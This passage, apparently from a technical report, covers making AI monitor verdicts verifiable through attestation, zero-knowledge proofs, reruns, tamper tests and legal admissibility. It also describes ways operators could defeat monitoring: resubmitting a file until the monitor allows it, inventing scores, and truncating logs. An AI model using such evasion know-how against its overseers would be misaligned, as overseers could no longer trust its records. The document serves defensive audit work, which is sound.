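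The difficulty is the time it takes to make a proof. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) gives about 120 seconds per proof for a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and Gopalakrishna cites about 15 minutes for one with 13 billion. Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion, so proving one of its verdicts would probably take at least two minutes, nearly 300 times as long as producing the verdict. A much smaller classifier's verdicts should be faster to prove because it does less arithmetic, but none of these works gives a measured time for one.

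Proofs are possible in principle for larger models. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applied its method to DeepSeek-V3, a very large language model, but describes the computation as intensive. Generating a proof currently takes too long for a gate to require one before acting, although a company could produce one for a single disputed verdict.

### Proving only the rule

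Many monitors work in two stages. A model produces findings, such as a score, and then a fixed rule turns the findings into a verdict. Proving only the second stage takes far less computation than proving both.

Gopalakrishna's threshold proof shows how this works. Count the score in thousandths, so that 0.03 becomes *v* = 30 and the highest score that still passes is 199. The company publishes a *commitment*

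C = [*v*]G + [*r*]H,

where G and H are public points on a curve and *r* is a random number that hides *v*. The file passes if *v* and 199 − *v* both lie between 0 and 65,535. The auditor can compute a commitment to the second number herself:

[199]G − C = [199 − *v*]G − [*r*]H.

The company then supplies a *range proof* for each commitment, which shows that the hidden number is in the permitted range. If the score had been 610, the second number would be −411, which arithmetic on the curve would turn into a number of about 76 digits. The company could not feasibly make a range proof for that number.

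Gopalakrishna measured 6.2 milliseconds to prove that a number of up to 32 bits meets a threshold and 1.0 millisecond to verify the proof. The proof is 608 bytes long.

*LatentAudit* (2026) extends this to a little more of the monitor's calculation. It checks whether a model's answer is faithful to the documents it retrieved by computing a distance from the difference between two lists of numbers, one taken from inside the model and one representing the documents. The proof covers this calculation and the comparison with a threshold, but not the language model that produced the first list.

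Mnemom, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, uses the two-stage approach commercially. Garden's *The First Zero-Knowledge Proof of AI Safety Judgment* explains that a language model reads an agent's reasoning and lists concerns, then a fixed program applies category weights and severity thresholds to reach "clear", "review needed" or "boundary violation". Mnemom runs this program in a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, which runs ordinary code and produces a proof that it ran correctly.

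Garden puts the cost at about $0.005 per proof, which is the vendor's own figure, and he does not give the hardware or proving time. He contrasts it with $1,000 to $10,000 or more for proving a large language model's whole run, which seems high given that research reports proving times of minutes for smaller models. At $0.005 per proof, proving all of a monitor's 10,000 daily verdicts would cost $50 a day.

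Mnemom proves every "boundary violation" but only a random 10 percent of other verdicts. A company trying to hide a leak would issue a false "clear", and sampling would miss a single false one 90 percent of the time. If there were twenty, the sample would include at least one 88 percent of the time. But the vendor draws the sample itself, so sampling deters its staff more than it constrains the vendor. An outside auditor should draw the sample instead.

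Garden acknowledges that the proof does not show that the language model's findings were right. It also doesn't show that the findings came from that model, so a dishonest operator could invent a score of 0.03 and correctly prove that it is below the 0.20 threshold. In the file-sending example, the proof would add almost nothing, because the signed record already contains the score and the threshold, and the auditor can compare them herself. The proof is useful when the findings have to stay confidential, as they might if they quote an agent's private reasoning.

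Gopalakrishna proposes joining the two techniques so that an enclave attests to the source of the score. The attestation contains a digest of the commitment, the proof depends on a digest of the attestation, and both use the same nonce, so nobody can replace just one of them. He has tested this only against a simulated attestation authority. He also mentions NiyamAI, which allows a tool call only after proving that a judging model ran.

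### Running the monitor again

The auditor can also have someone run the approved monitor on the same file and compare the result. This is much cheaper than proving a model's run, but the company has to have kept the following:

- the file and the proposed action, because a digest can confirm an input but cannot restore it;
- the model's weights, including any compressed version that the monitor actually ran;
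- the instructions given to the model, and anything it looked up at the time, such as search results;
- the software version and the type of processor;
- the settings for randomness, including the *seed*, the number from which the software generates its random choices;
- the full output as well as the final score.

Sharif's record for each output includes digests of the request, the output and the weights. It has no field for the seed or the other settings, so the auditor could use it to identify the model but not to repeat the run exactly. If the company rents its model, the provider may also have withdrawn it by the time the auditor asks.

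**Rerunning a monitor from a complete record may not reproduce the same output.** A language model chooses each token at random from a list of likely ones unless the operator turns this off, and small rounding differences remain even then. These differences arise because rounding depends on the order of addition. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in an order that can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests it is handling. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then diverge. Duddu and colleagues found that their judge's answers varied between runs even with its randomness setting fixed.

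The auditor should compare the recorded score with the scores from several repeated runs. If a file's recorded score is 0.03 and the repeated runs score it between 0.02 and 0.04, the record is believable. If they all score it near 0.6, either the record is false or a different monitor produced it. A file that scores near the threshold of 0.20 may pass in one run and fail in the next even if the record is honest.

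If the approved monitor would allow the file in a fraction *q* of its runs, the chance that it never allows the file in *n* independent runs is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* = 0.03 and *n* = 100, this is just under 5 percent. So if a hundred runs all block the file, the monitor would probably allow it less than 3 percent of the time.

A dishonest company can exploit the same variation. If the monitor wrongly allows a certain file one time in ten, a company that submits the file ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one "allow", and it can keep only that record. Attestation and a zero-knowledge proof would both confirm the record, because the approved monitor did return that verdict. Taking the seed from a number the partner supplies for each proposal would make this harder, and so would having an outside party count the monitor's runs.

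Someone also has to rerun the monitor honestly. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* has the agent or a replay service repeat the run, and uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the two outputs match closely enough. The proof does not show that the declared model produced the second output. It takes 174 to 750 milliseconds to generate, depending on the amount of output. The design also ties each proof to one verifier, who cannot use it to convince anyone else, so the partner's auditor could not use it as evidence in court.

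### Which method to use

The file-sending company should probably run its monitor in an enclave in an outside data centre, have the hardware attest the signing key, and keep the inputs. The partner's auditor can then have randomly chosen verdicts repeated in a similar enclave, without seeing the model's weights. A zero-knowledge proof of the whole model is worth considering only for a few disputed verdicts, or where nobody will trust the hardware maker.

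| Method | What it proves | Whom the auditor must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | An approved program produced this verdict from this input | The hardware maker or cloud provider, whoever guards the machine, and the provider of any model outside the enclave | 25–38% more delay and 98 ms per attestation for Jin and colleagues; about 4 ms once and 0.1 ms per signature in KNOX |
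| Zero-knowledge proof of the whole model | A model with these weights produced this output | The designers of the proof system and its software | About 2 minutes for 7 billion parameters and 15 minutes for 13 billion |
| Zero-knowledge proof of the rule | The fixed rule turns these findings into this verdict | Whoever supplied the findings | 6.2 ms for a simple threshold; $0.005 by Mnemom's own figure |
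| Running the monitor again | The approved monitor gives a similar result on the stored input | Whoever stored the input and whoever repeats the run | One more monitor run per check, plus storage for every input |

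## Testing the system and presenting its records as evidence

The company should try to break its own system before relying on it. The test results will also help if, years later, it has to show an auditor or a court what its records prove.

### An acceptance test

Testers can work on a copy of the live system that has separate signing keys. They start from genuine records and change one thing at a time.

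| Change | Expected result | What a wrong result reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing, and send a fresh "allow" | The gate sends the file | The signer and the gate disagree about the bytes, or the gate rejects everything |
| Save a genuine record to the archive and read it back | The signature verifies | The database alters numbers, text or spacing |
| Check a genuine record signed with a key the company has since retired | The auditor's verifier accepts it | The company has deleted an old public key |
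| Flip "block" to "allow" | The signature check fails | The gate skips the check or ignores its result |
| Alter one character of `item_digest` | The signature check fails | The signature does not cover the digest |
| Flip the verdict, sign with an attacker's key and put that key in the record | The gate rejects the unknown key | The gate trusts any key it finds in a record |
| Sign a new "allow" with a revoked key | The gate rejects the key | The gate's key list is out of date |
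| Send an "allow" that the gate has already used | The gate rejects the nonce | The gate forgets which requests it has closed |
| Sign an "allow" with the right nonce but another recipient's `action_digest` | The gate reports a mismatched action | A verdict on one action can release another |
| Delete the newest two records in a chain | The links match, but the outside checkpoint does not | The auditor's software mistakes an unbroken chain for a complete one |
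| Disconnect the key service | No valid verdict arrives, and the gate holds the file | The gate fails open, or the signer falls back to unsigned records |
| Make the archive's disk read-only | The gate holds the file | Files can leave without a record |
| Sign an "allow" with a score of 0.61 and a threshold of 0.20 | The auditor's software reports a contradiction | The software stops once the signature verifies |

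The tests need genuine records as well as altered ones, because a verifier that rejects everything passes every tampering test. *Who Assures the Verifier?* (2026) tests software for the EU's digital identity wallet with 36 invented transactions, 6 of them valid and 30 invalid. A program that rejected all of them would score 83 percent. The software is also told whether each signature is valid, so the transactions test the decision rules but not the signature library. The company's tests should use real signed bytes.

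Each bad record also has to fail for the intended reason. If testers replay a day-old "allow" to check the nonce, the verifier may reject it as expired, and a broken nonce check could go unnoticed. This is why the mismatched action in the table needs a valid signature and the right nonce. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) tests a health care example in which an insurance claim cites a particular test result. When the researchers substituted an earlier, genuine result for the same patient's case, their verifier rejected it and reported the mismatched reference as the reason.

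That verifier reads some of its requirements, such as whether a witness must have signed, from a settings file, and treats a missing setting as "not required". Leaving a line out of the file therefore weakens the verifier without causing an error. Testers should use the live system's exact settings.

### Contradictory records with valid signatures

Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, describes a program that decides whether the coding agents Claude Code and Codex may carry out an action. It logs each decision and can later issue a signed receipt for it. Zhou used a temporary signing key to make receipts with one thing wrong in each, then tested the verifier on 13 cases, including one genuine receipt. It got eight right but accepted five receipts whose decision, tool, reason, rule or time differed from the log entry they cited. After Zhou added the missing comparisons, it got the same 13 cases right.

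An outsider without the signing key couldn't have exploited this fault, but an operator who held the key could have given an auditor a signed "allow" that cited a logged "block", and the verifier would have accepted it.

Another 29 scenarios, several with genuine records, all gave the results Zhou expected. In one, Zhou deleted the newest entries and the chain still verified, as any plain hash chain would. A separate test used a 600-entry log with an outside checkpoint taken at entry 400. The checkpoint exposed truncation to 350 entries but not to 550, so the company should test truncation on both sides of a checkpoint.

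The program can also lose information before it computes a digest. Zhou gave the Codex version two commands, one that prints "a b" as a single piece of text and one that prints "a" and "b" separately. The program joined the pieces of each command with spaces, so both commands got the same digest. Zhou used artificial inputs and did not show that an attacker could exploit this. The company should still test its gate with pairs of nearly identical proposals and confirm that their digests differ.

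Zhou also tested the real agents, with a script choosing their actions, then checked the disk to see whether each file existed. All eight tests passed. Zhou found that Codex missed a denial because a logging tool held back the program's output until the program finished. The company should check the recipient's test mailbox as well as the gate's log, and repeat the tests whenever it adds software between the monitor and the gate.

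### What outside implementations have shown

A company's own tests may repeat its own misreading of a specification, which an outsider's implementation can expose.

Joel Hillier's verifier for version 0.2 of AIREP matched 17 of the project's 18 expected results. In the remaining case, his program stopped at a revoked key without checking the signature, and the project attributed the mismatch to an error in its expected results. Stopping early is safe for a gate, but an auditor might also want the signature result, because a valid signature from a revoked key suggests theft or a late revocation, while an invalid one suggests tampering.

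As Abak acknowledges, Hillier received the expected results along with the test cases, so the test was not blind. Hillier is independent of AIREP, but he has a stake in the field because he proposes his own verification standard in *AI Governance Verified*.

The result does not establish interoperability either, because the only outside producer, Emek Can Doğru's, writes version 0.1.2 records, while Hillier's program reads version 0.2. Both of the project's verifiers for the older version accepted Doğru's records on the first attempt, but the rules forbid relabelling old records as new ones. AIREP's own criteria for a stable release require outsiders to test a producer and a verifier together on the same version.

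Farley publishes *test vectors*, sample inputs with known correct results, alongside his draft. The minimum set contains:

- an ordinary receipt;
- a receipt with four hidden fields, with the Merkle root and a proof for each field;
- a chain of three receipts, with the correct links;
- a tampered Merkle proof, which a verifier must reject;
- a chain that mixes Ed25519 and ML-DSA-65 signatures;
- a receipt with a number of hidden fields that is not a power of two, such as five.

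Only the tampered proof in the set has to fail, so a verifier that accepted every signature could probably pass. Implementers should add their own altered receipts. Farley also has a separate set of negative examples, which covers the receipts with embedded keys and two ways of faking outside evidence: naming a trusted key without a valid signature from it, and having the receipt's signer vouch for itself.

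Michael Msebenzi's verifier, which exposed the June revision's conflict over which bytes to sign, also revealed three gaps that could have misled an implementer:

- The draft did not specify where in a receipt the link to the previous one belongs.
- Its 24-hour age limit, read literally, would have rejected every receipt in an older archive.
- It did not explain how to determine on which side each digest in a Merkle proof goes.

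Other formats have had similar gaps. *Cedulon* (2026), a draft format for trade receipts, called some encodings canonical in earlier revisions but defined them only in the latest one. A company that designs its own format should pay someone outside the project to write a verifier from the documentation alone.

### Wording a claim that the records can support

The company might tell its partner, "Our monitor checks every file our agents send." An auditor cannot test this as it stands. Zhao calls a claim about an AI agent *auditable* if it specifies a policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and a rule for deciding. Zhao adapted these elements from the conditions under which professional auditors accept an engagement. The company's claim could become:

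| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Every file sent outside the company needs a signed "allow" from leak-monitor 2.4.1 beforehand, with a score below 0.20, under the policy with digest 71fa...c690 |
| Actions and period | All files that agent-12 sent outside the company from 1 to 31 October 2026 |
| Records and writers | Signed verdicts (the outside monitoring firm), checkpoints (the partner) and the delivery log (the firm that runs the mail server) |
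| Decision rule | Zhao's three outcomes, below |

The company and the auditor should agree on all four before she opens the records, so that neither can adjust the rule to suit the result. She then reaches one of three conclusions:

- The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish a violation, such as a delivered file whose signed verdict was "block". One such file is enough, even if other records are missing. If the violation is a missing verdict, the verdict log has to be complete for that time.
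- The claim is *supported* if evidence shows that the records cover every file the agent sent, and each file met the policy.
- In every other case, the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

If the mail firm has lost its log for 14 October, the claim cannot be confirmed, even if every signature in the archive verifies, though records for another day could still contradict it. A full mail log supports the claim only if the agent had no other way to send files, and signatures and hash chains cannot show that.

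Many useful claims are narrower, and the company can often keep its point by describing exactly what somebody signed:

| Too strong | What the records can support |
|---|---|
| "The file was safe to send." | "On 5 October the monitoring firm's key signed an 'allow' for a file with this digest, with a score of 0.03." |
| "Our logs are tamper-proof." | "Anyone holding the partner's ten o'clock checkpoint can detect changes to the verdicts it covers." |
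| "A manager approved the transfer." | "The authorisation server signed an approval from this manager's account for this file and recipient." |
| "The partner received and opened the file." | "The partner's server signed a receipt for a file with this digest." |

No record in Zhao's examples could show what an approver understood or intended. Zhao has not tested the method on a real agent. The method also leaves out sampling and how large an error has to be to matter, which professional auditors would have to settle.

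The auditor should list the checks she ran as well as her conclusion. As *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* points out, a record that passes under weak settings may not meet the policy the parties agreed on.

To let her repeat the checks, the company should hand over the following:

- the signed record in its original bytes;
- the file and the proposed action;
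- the policy files;
- the proof that links the record to an outside checkpoint;
- any outside timestamp;
- the specification of the format.

She should get the public key from somewhere else, such as her own dated copy. In Zhou's system, a receipt and its supporting log extract total about two kilobytes, although the extract grows with the number of earlier entries that day. Checking both takes about 174 milliseconds.

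### Electronic seals in the EU

The eIDAS regulation, which the EU adopted in 2014 and revised in 2024, sets the legal effect of electronic signatures, seals and timestamps. Signatures are for individuals and seals are for organisations, so a monitoring firm would put a seal on its verdicts, though both can use the same mathematics. A court may not refuse a seal as evidence merely because it is electronic or falls short of the highest legal grade.

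The highest grade of seal is the *qualified* seal. To make one, an organisation needs a certified device and a certificate from a provider that a national authority supervises. A court then presumes that the sealed data are intact and came from the organisation named in the certificate. A court also presumes that the date and time in a qualified timestamp are accurate and that the data have not changed since. The other side can challenge either presumption with evidence.

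Neither presumption covers whether the content is true. If the company seals its own verdicts, a court will presume that the "allow" with a score of 0.03 came from the company and that nobody has altered it since. The partner suspects that the company invented the score before sealing it, which the presumption does not rule out. A seal from the outside monitoring firm would be much more useful to the partner.

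In *Mandato*, Racioppi (2026) plans to use these seals for AI agents. The Mandato program sits between an agent and its tools. Someone with authority signs a *mandate* that lists the tools the agent may use, the limits on each and the period covered. The program permits each tool call, refuses it or refers it to a person, and adds the decision to a hash-chained log. Racioppi modelled the mandate on the civil-law contract by which one person acts for another, so that lawyers would recognise its rules on delegation and revocation.

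The program periodically combines a batch of log records into a Merkle root. The basic design puts an ordinary RFC 3161 timestamp on the root, and the planned design adds qualified timestamps and seals from a supervised provider. Sealing only the roots is practical because the monitor does not have to call the provider for every verdict. A party relying on one record would have to prove that the sealed root includes it, and perhaps explain the Merkle proof to the judge.

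Racioppi describes a system still under construction and reports no measurements. The qualified seals and a service that would issue sealed extracts of the log for use in court are still goals. Racioppi's claim that an auditor could verify the log's completeness without trusting the operator seems too strong, because Racioppi concedes that an operator could suppress records before the next timestamp, and any call that avoids the program leaves no record. Racioppi also acknowledges that it is unsettled whether courts would treat a signed mandate as a legal act of delegation.

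### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, companies must build high-risk AI systems so that they can keep logs automatically for as long as they exist. The logs must record events that help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and follow its operation. A monitor's "block" verdict would probably count. Other articles require companies to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

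Article 12 does not require signatures, hash chains or timestamps, so a company could meet it with ordinary unsigned logs. Racioppi argues that what matters most under Article 12 is that a company can demonstrate its logs are complete and intact, but this goes beyond the text. A separate article requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their outputs. Signing verdicts can help meet that requirement, but the Act leaves the choice of method to the company.

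According to Zhao, the logging duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An agent that sends business files is probably not high-risk, but one that screens job applicants probably is. In late September 2026, a European standard on logging was awaiting approval and an international one was in its final draft. Companies should read both when they are published, since either could require more than the Act does.

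### Hash-verified records in US courts

In US federal courts, the party offering a record must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the record is what the party claims. Before December 2017, this usually meant calling a witness. Two additions to Rule 902 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now let a qualified person certify electronic records in writing:

- Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. The official note on the rule gives the usual method, which is to compare the digest of the copy with the digest of the original. It also allows other reliable methods, so a signature check would probably qualify.
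- Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system. The certificate must show that the system produces accurate results.

The offering party has to notify the other side and let it inspect the records and the certificate before trial.

In the file-sending company's case, an engineer could certify under Rule 902(14) that the copy in court matches the archive. That alone would not show that the archived record was unaltered, because the company might have changed it before anyone computed its digest. An outside signature or timestamp from October 2026 would be much stronger evidence against such a change than a digest the company computed after the dispute began. The certifier could be the company's own employee, so the partner should have its own expert repeat the check.

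A certificate establishes only that a record is authentic. The other side can still argue that the record is irrelevant, unreliable or *hearsay*, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts have generally held that a machine's own output is not hearsay because no person made the statement, so a hearsay objection to the score of 0.03 would probably fail. A manager's typed reason for overriding a "block" might be hearsay, but an exception for routine business records could cover it.

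Vermont passed a law in 2016 that presumes records on a blockchain to be authentic and their recorded times to be correct. The law states that this presumption does not extend to the truth of the records' contents.

Courts may also require proof that the score itself is reliable. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published for comment a proposed Rule 707, which would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony. Under such a rule, even if the signatures verified, the company would have to show that its monitor was a reliable way to detect leaks, with evidence such as its error rates on test files.
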